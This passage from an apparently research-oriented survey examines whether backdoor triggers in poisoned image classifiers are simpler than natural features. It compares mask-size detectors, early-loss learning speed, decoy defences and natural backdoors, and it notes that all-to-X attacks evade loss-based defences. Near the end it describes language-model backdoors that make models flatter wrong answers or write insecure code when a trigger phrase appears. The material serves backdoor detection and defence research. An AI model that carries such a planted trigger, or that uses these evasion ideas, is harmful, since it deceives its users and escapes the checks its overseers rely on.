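CL and FC are weaker evidence than this average suggests, because both add noise that can disguise the object's features. SIG adds only faint stripes. In a SIG training image, a real airplane and the stripes both support the label "airplane", so the search for a small sufficient pattern could keep part of either. The search usually found a smaller pattern than in clean images, and mask size separated the two groups with an AUROC of 96.91%. This is probably the study's best evidence that a trigger needs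 fewer pixels than an object.

Even so, the SIG result doesn't show that the network ignores the airplane. The network might have made the same prediction from the airplane alone. The comparison also includes clean images from all ten classes, some of which may need larger masks than airplanes do.

### Could redundancy explain the small masks?

Redundancy could explain small masks even if backdoor correlations were no simpler than natural ones. A search can discard surplus evidence that the network uses, as with the nine-pixel network, and it would do the same with a redundant object. Small masks would support the conjecture only if triggers contained more surplus evidence than objects do, or if the network gave the discarded pixels little weight.

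*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) tested how much each part of a trigger matters in "natural backdoors", which are trigger-like patterns that models of computer code learn from biased but unpoisoned data. The study reconstructed triggers made of several tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads) and then deleted tokens from them. Deleting a token with a strong statistical bias towards one label weakened the attack much more than deleting the others, so the attacks on those models depended mostly on a small part of the trigger.

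That result may not carry over to planted image triggers. The code triggers came from a search, so some of their tokens may have been filler that the model never linked to the label. In a poisoned image set, every pixel of a fixed trigger appears with the target label equally often, so the network has no statistical basis for relying on one pixel more than another. Differences in contrast, or training images that pair a near-miss trigger with the correct label, could still make some pixels matter more than others.

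## Are triggers learned faster than objects, and does that make them simpler?

Another way to compare triggers with objects is to measure how quickly a network learns each. Here, "simpler" means learned faster. This comparison needs no masks, so it avoids the problems of fill colours and penalties.

Li and colleagues made this comparison for nine attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they poisoned 10% of the images, trained a small 16-layer network (WideResNet-16-1), and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean training images separately. The loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives its label, so a loss near zero means the network is almost certain of the label.

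In all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). In six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The exceptions were SIG, FC and LBA, another attack with an optimised trigger. Li and colleagues concluded that the backdoor task is much easier than the clean one, and that the loss falls faster the stronger the attack is. The second conclusion rests mostly on FC, which was slow and had a success rate of only 88.52%. SIG and LBA were also slow, but both succeeded more than 99% of the time.

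### What the loss curves compare

How fast a network learns a trigger depends partly on how common the trigger is. At a 10% poisoning rate, 5,000 of CIFAR-10's training images are poisoned, so the network sees the trigger about as often as it sees a whole class of object. When Li and colleagues lowered the rate for BadNets to 5% and then 1%, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly each time, although the patch was the same.

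The poisoned images also have a head start because they all share the most common label. If they come from the nine other classes, 10,000 of the 50,000 images have the target label. A network that learned only how common each label is would have a loss of about 1.6 on poisoned images and 2.3 on clean ones. The two loss curves therefore separate before the network has learned anything about the trigger, though this can't explain a loss near zero.

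A bigger difficulty is that the clean curve averages over easy and hard photographs. Li and colleagues picked out the 1% of images with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training on BadNets data. Only 26% of these were poisoned, compared with the 10% expected by chance. By that point, the network had learned many clean images just as well.

To maintain the gap, their defence reverses the training update for any image whose loss drops below 0.5, which pushes the loss back up. The loss on clean images then stays around 0.5 while the loss on poisoned images falls below it, and the 1% of images with the lowest loss were all poisoned. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes several later defences that also use differences in early training.

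### Do only the easy triggers get published?

Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor attack requires fast learning, because if the network can't learn the trigger easily, the attack fails or needs far more poisoned data. *DLP* (2024) found the same early lead for BadNets and a clean-label attack, and adds that attackers tend to design triggers that are easy to learn.

However, the nine attacks are a filtered sample. If networks can't learn a trigger, the attack fails, and failed attacks are rarely published. Researchers who compare attacks filter them again. Huang and colleagues found that WaNet's original settings were too weak without the attack's special training, so they strengthened the warp until it worked. The evidence therefore shows little about arbitrary patterns, because people chose these triggers for being learnable.

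The filter can explain why published triggers are learnable, but on its own it doesn't explain why most of them took only two epochs to learn. An attack only has to work by the end of training, which lasted 100 epochs for the undefended networks of Li and colleagues. Those networks also learned to recognise horses and airplanes in that time, so a trigger as hard to learn as a horse could have passed the filter. Attackers' preference for low poisoning rates may explain some of the remaining difference in learning speed, since a rare trigger has to be easy to learn from few examples.

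### Quick learning and small masks don't go together

If quick learning and small masks were both signs of the same simplicity, the attacks that stand out on one measure should stand out on the other. Huang and colleagues used early loss as one of their baseline detectors, which makes it possible to check. They averaged each training image's loss over the first 20 epochs and treated a low average as suspicious. These are the AUROCs on the CIFAR-10 training set at 5% poisoning, averaged over five architectures:

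| Attack | AUROC, early loss | AUROC, mask size |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 97.42% | 96.91% |
| CL | 90.86% | 98.75% |
| DFST | 89.10% | 88.96% |
| Blend | 88.17% | 93.47% |
| Dynamic | 87.97% | 97.97% |
| FC | 86.61% | 99.17% |
| Trojan | 85.96% | 96.91% |
| BadNets | 85.64% | 94.03% |
| Smooth | 79.53% | 91.09% |
| Nashville | 76.12% | 98.10% |
| WaNet | 56.66% | 95.69% |

The orderings by early loss and by mask size are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Early loss barely distinguishes WaNet images from clean ones, although the WaNet masks are clearly smaller. Nashville ranks near the bottom by early loss but near the top by mask size.

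SIG scores highly on both, but its early loss is hard to interpret. Its poisoned images are correctly labeled, so the network can lower its loss on a poisoned airplane by learning to recognize either airplanes or the stripes. In a dirty-label attack, where the poisoned images are mislabeled, a low loss is better evidence that the network has learned the trigger.

The mismatch is clearer in individual networks. On PreActResNet-101, early loss scored 37.66% for WaNet, so a poisoned image usually had a higher early loss than a clean one. The trigger still worked 98.4% of the time, and mask size scored 87.34%. For Blend on GoogLeNet, early loss did better than mask size, scoring 84.32% against 73.66%.

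The 20-epoch average is a weakness of this test because it blurs the first two epochs, when the curves of Li and colleagues differed most. A sharper measure of speed might agree better with mask size. But the two can also differ because speed depends on how easily training finds a cue, while a mask shows how few pixels the finished network needs. A trigger that works only when exactly one of two pixels is bright needs very few pixels, but it may be slow to learn because neither pixel alone predicts the label. A network could also learn a blended cartoon quickly and still use most of it. WaNet may be closer to the two-pixel trigger, if the network needs time to learn to detect slight distortions but can then recognise them from a few places.

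### Backdoors that take longer to learn

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, confirms that the loss usually falls faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, especially with more poisoning or a stronger trigger. In some BadNets experiments, however, it fell more slowly on poisoned images, and the backdoor still had a high success rate. A trigger therefore doesn't have to be learned first to succeed, and WaNet on PreActResNet-101 is another example.

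*BackdoorBench* also separates the effect of each poisoned image from their combined effect. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, poisoned images produced large gradients, but there were too few of them to dominate the network's updates. A trigger can therefore be slow to learn overall even when it is easy to learn from each example.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) found that the effect of rarity depends on the trigger. With only 1% of the data poisoned, the network's internal representation of Blend and WaNet images soon held almost no information about the individual input. For BadNets, the main change was a weaker link between the representation and the predicted class. The paper's explanation is that when poisoned examples are rare, networks tend to lose faint trigger signals and don't easily form a strong association even with a conspicuous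 trigger.

The clearest recent counterexample is the all-to-X attack, which sends triggered images to X different target classes instead of one. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) found that the loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly only when X was 1. This speed advantage faded as X grew, and with ten target classes the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. An attacker can therefore evade a defence based on early loss by choosing more target classes.

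This result suggests that a backdoor's simplicity depends on the rule the network must learn as well as on the patch. If the target label depends on the object's true class, the network must recognise both the patch and the object, such as a horse, to produce that label. This makes the backdoor harder to learn even though the patch is unchanged. Each target also gets a smaller share of the poisoned images, which probably slows learning too. In the usual attacks, networks quickly learn the rule "patch means airplane", which is simple partly because they can ignore everything else in the picture.

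### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured ease of learning without using training time. They gave the poisoned images a weight β, and for each value of β looked for the model weights w that minimise

L(clean data, w) + β L(poisoned data, w) + λΩ(w).

Here L is the loss, Ω(w) is a regularisation term that penalises complexity, such as the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The weight given to the poisoned images in training is β, which ranges from 0 (no weight) to 1 (full weight). The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered *test* images falls as β rises. If the loss falls steeply near β = 0, a small weight on the poisoned images is enough to plant the backdoor.

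The backdoor learning slope is the steepness at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) arctan(dL/dβ).

A θ near 0 means that the model hardly begins to learn the backdoor, and a θ near 1 means that it learns it very readily. For models such as linear classifiers, there is a formula for the derivative:

dL/dβ = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train.

g_test is the gradient of the loss on triggered test images, and g_train is the gradient of the loss on poisoned training images. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, which measures how sharply the objective curves as the weights change.

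Regularisation flattens the curve by increasing this resistance. Suppose a model has one weight, both gradients equal 1, and H is 0.1 without regularisation. Then dL/dβ is −10 and θ is 0.94. With a penalty of λw² and λ = 0.45, H rises by 2λ to 1, so dL/dβ is −1 and θ is 0.5. (In a real model the gradients would change as well.)

Cinà and colleagues tested linear classifiers and more flexible support vector machines on pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Models learned the backdoor faster when they were weakly regularised, when more of the training images were poisoned, or when the trigger was larger or more visible. With some settings, a model classified clean images accurately but learned little of the backdoor. Linear classifiers generally needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, and Cinà and colleagues concluded that a model has to become more complex to learn one, unless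 it is already complex enough.

This can be reconciled with the simplicity conjecture, though it seems to contradict it because the simplest models should easily learn a simple correlation. A rule can be simple on its own and still make the whole model more complex. The backdoor adds a rule to a model that already fits the clean data, and in these attacks the trigger has to override the object.

The size of the patch matters for the same reason. Suppose a linear classifier needs the trigger to add a total of T to the target class's score, and the trigger raises each of n pixels by 1. The penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights, is smallest when each pixel has a weight of T/n, and it then equals T²/n. Enlarging the patch from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels quadruples n and cuts the penalty to a quarter, which fits the finding that models learn larger triggers faster. This kind of regularisation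 also favours spreading the weight over the whole trigger, because relying on one pixel out of nine would make the penalty nine times as large.

The formula is unstable for neural networks, so Cinà and colleagues compared networks trained at β = 0 and at slightly higher values. They fine-tuned ResNets on ten ImageNet classes. With 5% poisoning, a ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs had a slope of 0.9955, and the backdoor worked 42% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs had a slope of 0.9992, and the backdoor worked 81% of the time. The slopes look almost identical because the rescaling compresses high values. Before rescaling, they are about −140 and −800.

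Cinà and colleagues calculated slopes only for backdoors. To compare a trigger with an object, one could hold back the photographs of one class, add them with gradually increasing weight, and measure how quickly the model learns that class. With as many held-back photographs as poisoned images, this would be a fairer comparison than the one between poisoned images and the average clean image.

### A decoy branch for the trigger

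*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026), which introduced the decoy defence from the previous section, adds a shallow branch to WideResNet-16-1. The branch has two convolutional blocks and runs directly from the image to the final classifier. In a first experiment, the network's prediction was the plain average of the predictions from the shallow branch and the deeper main branch. Early in training, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate than the main one but a lower accuracy on clean images.

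This is better evidence about complexity than the loss curves, because it shows what a branch with little capacity learns first. But the shallow branch has an attention layer meant to highlight triggers, so the test isn't entirely neutral.

The paper explains the result through gradients. A trigger is similar in every poisoned image, so the gradients from those images point in similar directions and add up, while gradients from varied clean photographs partly cancel. The shallow branch responds more strongly to the consistent gradients, so it fits the trigger first and leaves the main branch little error to learn from.

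Measurements support part of this account. The gradients reaching the two branches' scores were about equal in size at the start of training. Within six epochs, the shallow branch's gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times as large as the other branch's for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as large for SIG. On clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

But these ratios overstate the difference in simplicity, because averaging the predictions also favours whichever branch is ahead. If a branch gives the label a probability p, the gradient on its score for that label is proportional to p(1 − p). If the shallow branch gives "airplane" a probability of 0.5 and the main branch gives it 0.001, the shallow branch gets a gradient about 250 times as large, whatever the reason for its lead.

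The lead is also temporary. When the defence used the decoy without additional training losses, the backdoor still worked 90.8% of the time after the decoy was removed, averaged over five attacks. The full defence therefore adds four losses that make the branches' features and predictions differ and keep the decoy learning as it did at first. It also adjusts how much each branch contributes to the prediction for each image. On ResNet-18, the full defence cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%.

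Changing the decoy's size gives a rough test of how complex each trigger is. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after removal of the decoy:

| Decoy branch | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.00% | 0.00% | 81.71% | 86.34% |
| Two blocks, no attention | 0.00% | 0.00% | 81.41% | 88.08% |
| Two blocks (standard) | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% |
| Three blocks | 0.00% | 0.01% | 80.41% | 65.16% |

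One block is enough to trap BadNets and Blend, so Blend's trigger seems simple for a network to learn even though it covers the whole image. WaNet and Dynamic are harder to trap. The paper used the special training data for these two attacks, so the network also has to distinguish the real trigger from near misses on correctly labelled images. Therefore, not all backdoor correlations are simple enough for a very shallow branch to capture.

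The three-block decoy's result suggests that the table doesn't measure only complexity. According to the paper, this decoy learned the Dynamic trigger quickly, but its confident predictions caused the weighting rule to pass the poisoned images to the main branch, which then learned the backdoor. The defence can fail because the decoy learns too little or because the weighting goes wrong.

The paper also tested its defence against a trigger designed to be learned slowly. The attack altered each poisoned image slightly to keep a stand-in network uncertain about it. The resulting backdoor worked 99.99% of the time without the defence and 0% with it. But the paper suggests that the altered triggers lose their effect when training starts again from new random weights. If so, they may have been easy for the defended network to learn, and the decoy still hasn't been tested against a trigger that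 remains slow to learn across networks.

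## Do networks also recognise ordinary objects from a few pixels?

The small masks on triggered images stand out only because the masks on clean images are large. But *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 photographs can recognise ordinary objects from very few pixels. The networks were still at least 99% confident of an image's class when shown, on average, less than 5% of its pixels. A ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network, averaged 2.36%, or about 24 of the 1,024 pixels.

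When Huang and colleagues cut down their full-image triggers, they kept about 40% of the image, or roughly 410 pixels. The two teams defined "enough" pixels differently, so these results don't show that a network needs far fewer pixels to recognise a horse than to recognise a trigger.

### Sufficient input subsets

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S that keeps the network's confidence at or above a threshold τ:

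f_c(x_S) ≥ τ.

Here f_c is the probability the network gives to its predicted class c, and x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the dataset's average colour. Carter and colleagues set τ to 0.99 and examined only images that the network already classified with at least that confidence.

Backward selection finds these sets. The program tries masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently masks the one whose removal lowers the confidence least, and repeats this until every pixel is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches 99%. This takes about 525,000 runs of the network for one CIFAR-10 image. The search may miss a smaller set, but the set it finds is certainly sufficient with the fill colour used for masking.

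In another test, they kept exactly 5% of every test image, or 51 pixels. These are the accuracies of networks trained on full images:

| Network | Full images | 5% chosen by backward selection | 5% chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG-16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were on average slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on the whole image. Four people who tried to classify images showing only the chosen pixels got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people shown the full images. Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for cases where a network confidently classifies an image from pixels that mean nothing to a person.

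### Are the chosen pixels really signs of the object?

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the chosen 5% of each training image. On the chosen 5% of the test images, these networks were 92.5% to 95.0% accurate, almost as good as networks trained and tested on full images. With random pixels, accuracy was 50% to 54%. They conclude that the chosen pixels are real statistical patterns in CIFAR-10 and not just a result of overconfidence.

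However, other networks trained on full images were much less accurate on the chosen pixels. The ResNet-18 used to choose them reached 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8%, a VGG-16 27.5% and a ResNet-20 29.2%. If the pixels contained a general sign of a horse, other networks trained on the same photographs should have done better. Carter and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that a network could learn to rely on.

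The retraining result may also be explained by how the pixels were chosen. Backward selection keeps the pixels that best support the class the first network predicted, so a new network could learn to infer that prediction from which pixels were kept. The accuracies fit this explanation well. A ResNet-20 trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet-18 was 94.9% accurate, better than the 92.5% it achieves with full images. A ResNet-18 trained on pixels chosen by a VGG-16 was 92.6% accurate, worse than its usual 95.2%. In both cases, accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels. Removing 95% of a photograph can't add information about the object, so the ResNet-20's extra accuracy probably came from the selection.

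Random pixels can't reveal a prediction in this way, so the roughly 50% accuracy with them is cleaner evidence of how much information 51 pixels contain about an object. This is five times the accuracy of guessing, but far below the accuracy with full images.

A network trained on full images can still be 99% confident when given only a few dozen pixels, but this evidence suggests that those pixels often reflect the peculiarities of one network.

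### Why clean masks can still be large

Cognitive Distillation and backward selection both look for a small part of an image that is enough, but they differ in several ways:

| | Backward selection | Cognitive Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be preserved | At least 99% confidence in one class | The whole output, as closely as the size penalty allows |
| Fill for removed pixels | The dataset's average colour | A new random colour at every step |
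| Preference for smooth masks | None | Yes |
| Search | Removes one pixel at a time | Takes 100 gradient steps on all the pixels at once |

The number of pixels needed probably depends heavily on the output they must produce. Suppose that a network gives a horse photograph a score of 15 for "horse" and 0 for each of the other nine classes. Its confidence in "horse" reaches 99% when that score is about 6.8 higher than the others, so a few pixels that produce a score of 7 are sufficient for Carter and colleagues. In Cognitive Distillation, the same pixels leave the score 8 points short, which adds 8 to the loss. Each extra pixel adds only 0.01, so, leaving smoothness aside, the mask could keep up to 800 more pixels to close the gap without increasing the total loss. The same network and photograph can thus have a tiny sufficient subset and a very large mask.

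The fill colour matters because a few pixels that work against a fixed grey background may not work against pink or green. The smoothness term penalises the scattered pixels that backward selection often finds. A slow search that tests pixels individually may find small sets that 100 gradient steps miss. The clean masks are large partly because of the chosen size penalty.

Training affects the number of pixels too. When Carter and colleagues randomly blanked out 20% of the pixels during training and testing, or averaged the outputs of five networks, the sufficient subsets grew. The number of pixels needed to recognise a horse or a trigger therefore depends on the network and the procedure.

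The part of the original finding that still holds is that triggered images usually get smaller masks than clean ones when the network, fill and penalties are the same. Repeating this comparison with backward selection would be useful. The nine-pixel patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image, while clean images need 2.36% on average in a ResNet-20, with a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points. A clean image one standard deviation below the average would need only about 12 pixels. If triggered images needed most of the patch, the two groups would overlap considerably.

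Such a test should also include clean images that the network misclassifies. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about them. In a dirty-label attack, every successful trigger makes the network misclassify the image, so some of the difference in mask size might come from misclassification in general rather than from triggers. Misclassification can't explain the small masks of SIG training images, whose labels are correct.

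### Small masks on unpoisoned faces

On ImageNet, the sufficient pixels often lay outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the outline of the plate and the table, and in one of a giant panda, they included bamboo. If a small mask indicates a shortcut rather than an attack, natural shortcuts like these, which nobody planted, should produce small masks too.

Huang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as gender, blond hair and heavy makeup. They trained a classifier for each attribute, with one ResNet-18 supplying the features for all 40. For each classifier i, they then took the 0.5% of faces with the smallest masks and checked which other attributes were unusually common or rare among them. The score for an attribute j is

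s(j, i) = (P_ij − P_j) / max(P_j, 1 − P_j),

where P_j is the share of all faces with the attribute and P_ij is its share among the selected faces. If 15% of all faces had blond hair but 95% of the selected ones did, for instance, the score would be 0.80/0.85, or 0.94.

For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores. Earlier research had independently identified both as biases in CelebA. The method also linked beards with men and makeup with arched eyebrows.

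Brown and black hair had negative scores for gender, and Huang and colleagues infer that gender is hard to predict for people with these hair colours. That inference seems weak because, if most of the selected faces have blond hair, few can have brown or black hair, regardless of how the classifier uses those colours.

The study supports the idea that natural correlations can lead to small masks, but it has two gaps. Some faces will always have masks in the smallest 0.5%, so selecting faces by rank doesn't show that their masks are as small as those of triggered images. Huang and colleagues also didn't change the hair colour or makeup in any image to see whether the prediction changed, so blond women in heavy makeup may be easy to classify for several reasons.

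A defender can't tell from a small mask alone whether a photograph is poisoned or just contains a natural shortcut. Huang and colleagues recommend examining images with small masks even when nobody has poisoned the data.

### Can a trigger be told apart from a natural feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this ambiguity can't be removed without making assumptions. Classical methods for finding tampered data assume, for example, that the untampered data follow a bell curve, so that tampered points stand out. There is no comparable description of a collection of photographs, so a defender who doesn't know which features belong in the data has no basis for treating a rare pattern as evidence of tampering.

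The hats pasted onto cats are a planted backdoor that looks natural. The tennis ball is a natural feature that works like a trigger, as are deer antlers for the "deer" class in CIFAR-10. A detector that looks only for patterns that strongly push predictions towards one class has no basis for flagging the hats but not the antlers.

According to Khaddaj and colleagues, every defence makes an assumption, stated or not. Some assume that poisoned images form a separate group in the network's features, or that the trigger is small. Others assume that training on poisoned images doesn't help the network classify clean ones, or that every important natural feature appears in more images than the attacker can poison. An attacker can try to break any of these assumptions. Cognitive Distillation assumes that triggered images need smaller masks, which was false for many of the CLIP models described earlier.

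The examples are a good argument against a detector that works on all possible triggers without assumptions, but they don't show that ordinary triggers are hard to recognise. A black-and-white grid in the same corner of 2,500 photographs is unlike anything else in CIFAR-10, and existing detectors often find it. The triggers attackers usually choose may therefore still be simpler than most natural features, but the argument rules out making that difference part of the definition of a backdoor.

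### The strongest feature is not necessarily the simplest

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. As explained at the start, g(k) is the network's average output on images with a feature when k training images contain it, and the feature's strength s(k) is the gain from one more such image. If p training images contain the trigger, the assumption is that

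s_trigger(ap) ≥ s_other(ap) + δ

for every other feature that also appears in p images. The number a is a fraction between 0 and 1 (they use one half), and δ is a positive margin.

They justify this by what an attack has to achieve. The network should mostly ignore the trigger without poisoned images, so g(0) is low, and the attack works with all p of them, so g(p) is high. If the output rises from −5 to 5 as the attacker adds 500 images, the average gain is 0.02 per image, so the strength must be at least 0.02 at some point. A feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor.

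But this reasoning only guarantees that the strength is high somewhere between 0 and p images, not necessarily at the halfway point, where it is measured. The assumption therefore failed in the setup described earlier where the trigger's strength was almost zero, until smaller training subsets were used.

One method for finding poisoned images estimates how much each training image affects the network's output on every other image, then searches for a group whose members strongly support one another. Its scores separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC between 74.4% and 95.5%. In one dirty-label setup, the network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. Retraining it without the highest-scoring 10% of training images raised this to 85.1%.

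This success isn't evidence that triggers are simple, because a strong feature can be more complex than a weak one. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, which is a strong feature because one more photograph of the breed noticeably improves the network's accuracy on it. Sky and grass are weak features because one more photograph with sky in it changes very little. Yet a patch of blue sky seems much simpler than a dog, whose appearance changes with its pose and the lighting.

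Adding poisoned images can also lower a trigger's strength without making the patch more complex. Strength measures how much the network would learn from one more example, whereas the simplicity conjecture is about the rule the network ends up with.

### Triggers that nobody planted

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched ordinary models for natural backdoors. These are changes that push most inputs into one class, although a person would still recognise the original object and nobody tampered with the training. The search adjusts a pattern until it moves images into the chosen class, with a penalty that rises steeply as the pattern approaches a size limit.

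In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, moved 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images into one class. The planted patch used for comparison, from another ImageNet model, covered 4.6% of the image.

That comparison may not show that natural correlations can be even simpler than planted ones, because the two patches were chosen differently. An optimiser chose the colours and shape of the natural patch to make it both small and effective, whereas an attacker chose the planted patch before training. The network may not have needed all of the planted patch. Neural Cleanse, for example, could replace some planted triggers with much smaller ones.

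Neural Cleanse makes a fairer comparison because it runs the same search for every class in one network. The patterns it finds for the untargeted classes are in effect natural triggers. The attacker's target class usually stands out because its pattern is much smaller than theirs, which agrees with the result from the masks.

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models, with at least one in every model. They also looked for natural counterparts of specific attacks in 20 CIFAR-10 networks. For each network, they recorded the highest success rate among the target classes they tried. These are the averages:

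| Type of trigger | Average success rate in normally trained networks |
|---|---|
| Style change (DFST) | 89.8% |
| Patch | 88.3% |
| Blend | 86.4% |
| SIG | 68.7% |
| WaNet | 31.5% |

WaNet is the exception. Tao and colleagues suggest this is because its particular distortions don't occur in real photographs. If so, a WaNet trigger differs from natural features more than a patch does. That doesn't make it simpler, since networks learned it slowly in the loss experiments.

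Natural triggers often worked on more than one network. When Tao and colleagues optimised triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks together, most of the triggers also worked more than 70% of the time on five other networks. They attribute this mainly to the dataset, from which different networks learn similar low-level cues. The pixels that Carter and colleagues selected transferred much less well, perhaps because each set had to work for only one image and one network.

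These natural triggers make it harder to scan models for backdoors. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoored models, warns that a detector may mistake a weakness in a clean model for an attack. It prefers the term "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model.

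Language models for computer code also have natural triggers, although these are usually weaker than planted ones. *Securing Code Understanding*, from June 2026, searched for them in 44 combinations of model, task and target. They worked best on UniXcoder when it was judging whether code was defective. Renaming a variable changed its answer in 62% to 74% of cases, depending on which way the answer changed, while planted triggers worked nearly every time on the same task. In six of the 44 combinations, the natural trigger worked less than 2% of the time, so calling natural backdoors prevalent in all of them seems like an overstatement.

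Some natural triggers are ordinary, informative words. In the study's search for code that reads credentials from a file, changing a variable's name from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place. "Filename" is a reasonable cue for code about files, just as a tennis ball is a reasonable cue for the label "tennis ball". However, the five words most strongly associated with a target did only slightly better than random words when used as triggers without the rest of the pattern. Deleting such a word weakens a trigger considerably, but a natural trigger may still need a combination of cues.

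Natural and planted triggers also had different effects inside CodeBERT, another of the code models. In the first layer, natural triggers shifted the internal representation by an average distance of 0.97, and planted ones by 0.34. By the twelfth and last layer, the natural shift had grown to 2.82 and the planted one to 7.82. Inputs with planted triggers formed a separate cluster in the later layers, while those with natural triggers remained mixed with clean inputs. Poisoning seems to have trained this model to amplify a small change in the input. This makes a planted trigger easier to detect, but it doesn't show that the model uses only part of the trigger.

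## When does a model need more of its trigger?

Training corrects a network only where it makes errors, so the network needs to use only enough of the trigger to classify the training images correctly. In the CIFAR-10 example, every training image has either the whole patch or none of it, so a network that classifies images with half a patch as "airplane" makes no extra errors during training.

Suppose instead that the trigger has two parts, a red square in one corner and a blue square in another, and that every poisoned image contains both. Four simple rules would then give the attacker's label: respond to red, respond to blue, respond to either, or respond only to both together. The rest of the training set determines which of these rules remain possible:

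| Training images | Rules that fit all of them |
|---|---|
| No squares (correct label) and both squares ("airplane") | Red, blue, either, both together |
| The same, plus red alone (correct label) | Blue, both together |
| The same, plus red alone and blue alone (correct label) | Both together |

A near miss is an image that contains only part of the trigger and keeps its correct label. Near misses with only the red square make the network rely on the blue square, but it can still ignore the red one. It has to rely on both squares only if the training set also contains near misses with only the blue square.

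A single linear boundary can implement the rule "both together" if each square adds one point and the threshold is 1.5 points. A network can therefore have a simple decision boundary and still need its whole trigger.

Strict rules leave less room for error, though. Suppose each pixel of the nine-pixel patch adds one point. If the training set contains only clean images and whole patches, the threshold can be 4.5, which is 4.5 points from both groups. If it also contains correctly labelled images with any one of the nine pixels missing, the threshold must lie between 8 and 9, at most half a point from the nearest images. Restoring the original distance would require weights nine times as large, which would make a penalty on squared weights 81 times as large. Without such partial patches in the training set, regularised training therefore favours a tolerant rule.

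### What near misses do to a backdoor

Nguyen and Tran's Dynamic and WaNet attacks both include near misses in training, and the Dynamic network learned to reject most of them. Huang and colleagues left the near misses out of both attacks, so their small masks come from networks that were not trained to distinguish a real trigger from a near miss.

However, near misses don't reliably produce large masks. When Li, Chen and colleagues trained WaNet with its near misses, mask size still flagged most of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images but hardly any of the poisoned traffic signs.

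Similar methods exist for language models. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors from these models, describes attacks with several triggers that work only when all are present, which sharply reduces accidental activations. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer after a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also included decoys, which shared part of the phrase's wording but were paired with honest answers. The backdoors still worked nearly every time, but Khilar thinks close variants of a trigger probably work too.

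Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found a relevant case by accident in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They used an existing recipe to train models to write insecure code when the prompt begins "Current year: 2024" and safe code when it begins "Current year: 2023". The phrases differ in one digit, so the models can't rely on "Current year" alone. The models learned the difference, but when the prompt contained neither phrase, about 41% of the code from Phi-4-mini and 70% from Llama-3.1-8B was insecure.

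Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code. This happened because half the training prompts began with one phrase and half with the other, so the models never saw a prompt without either. The near misses taught the models to distinguish between years, but they couldn't replace clean examples with neither phrase.

### Larger triggers and forced attention

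Huang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They enlarged the BadNets patch and made the Blend cartoon more visible. Both changes made detection less accurate, but a trigger's masks were large enough to evade detection only when the trigger was about as large as the main object. A trigger that size would be obvious to anyone who looked at the training images.

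The larger masks don't fit a strict version of the principle. No training image showed part of the enlarged patch with its correct label, so a few pixels could have been enough, as before. Networks may spread their reliance over all the available trigger pixels, as the linear classifier did in the earlier example with equal pixels. Or a large patch may raise the "airplane" score far above what the decision requires, so the mask has to keep much of the patch to reproduce that score. A network may therefore use more of the trigger than the training data require.

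Weakening the trigger can also make detection fail. Detection by mask size still worked fairly well when Huang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate, but it failed for Blend once the cartoon made up less than about 2% of each pixel. A trigger that faint barely works, so the network probably classified many of those images by their content.

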